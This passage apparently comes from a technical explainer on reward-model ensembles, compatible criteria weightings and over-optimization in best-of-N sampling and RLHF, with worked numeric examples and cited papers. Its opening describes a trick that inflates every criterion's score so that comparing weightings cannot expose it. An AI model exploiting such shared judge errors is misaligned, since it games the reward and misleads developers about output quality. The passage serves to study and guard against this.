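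Keeping every compatible weighting has the same limit. If a trick raises an answer's marks for correctness, clarity and caution by 0.1 each, the answer's score rises by 0.1 under every weighting. Its highest score, lowest score and regret all improve, so comparing the weightings doesn't reveal the trick.

Shared errors do more harm when the search covers many candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on how much the selected answer's score can exceed its true quality on average. Apart from a constant, the limit grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that part of the limit by about 73%. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare.

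Checking the ensemble against one stronger judge is only a partial solution, because that judge's mistakes look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks whose errors are unrelated, such as a program that verifies the answer and a separate judge model.

### Training still needs one number

Best-of-N sampling can use any of these methods, since the developer only has to pick an output. Standard RLHF needs a single reward for each output, so the developer has to combine the scores before training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also reduces the rewards implied by several models to one number per answer, the lowest, and defines a single final model from those numbers.

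Training on the lowest score can be too cautious. In the earlier example, where a system's squared scores can add up to at most 1, the output with the highest guaranteed score is the one the system would produce under equal weights. That output can fall 42% short of the achievable value.

Minimising the largest relative loss works much better in this example. The best output scores about 0.86 on correctness and 0.36 on each of the other criteria, and it never loses more than 14%, slightly better than the centroid's 15%. But to calculate the loss, the developer has to know the best achievable value under each weighting. The example has a formula for that, but with a language model it could mean a separate training run for every corner of the set.

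The calculation takes much less compute in best-of-N sampling. For each ordered pair of candidates, a linear program finds the largest lead the second can have over the first, so 16 candidates require 240 small programs. An ensemble takes more compute, because every member has to score every output. Hahami and colleagues mention a less compute-intensive use of uncertainty from another 2026 paper, in which only the hard cases go to a stronger judge. A developer could use the compatible set in the same way, returning an answer automatically when every weighting ranks it first and asking a person otherwise.
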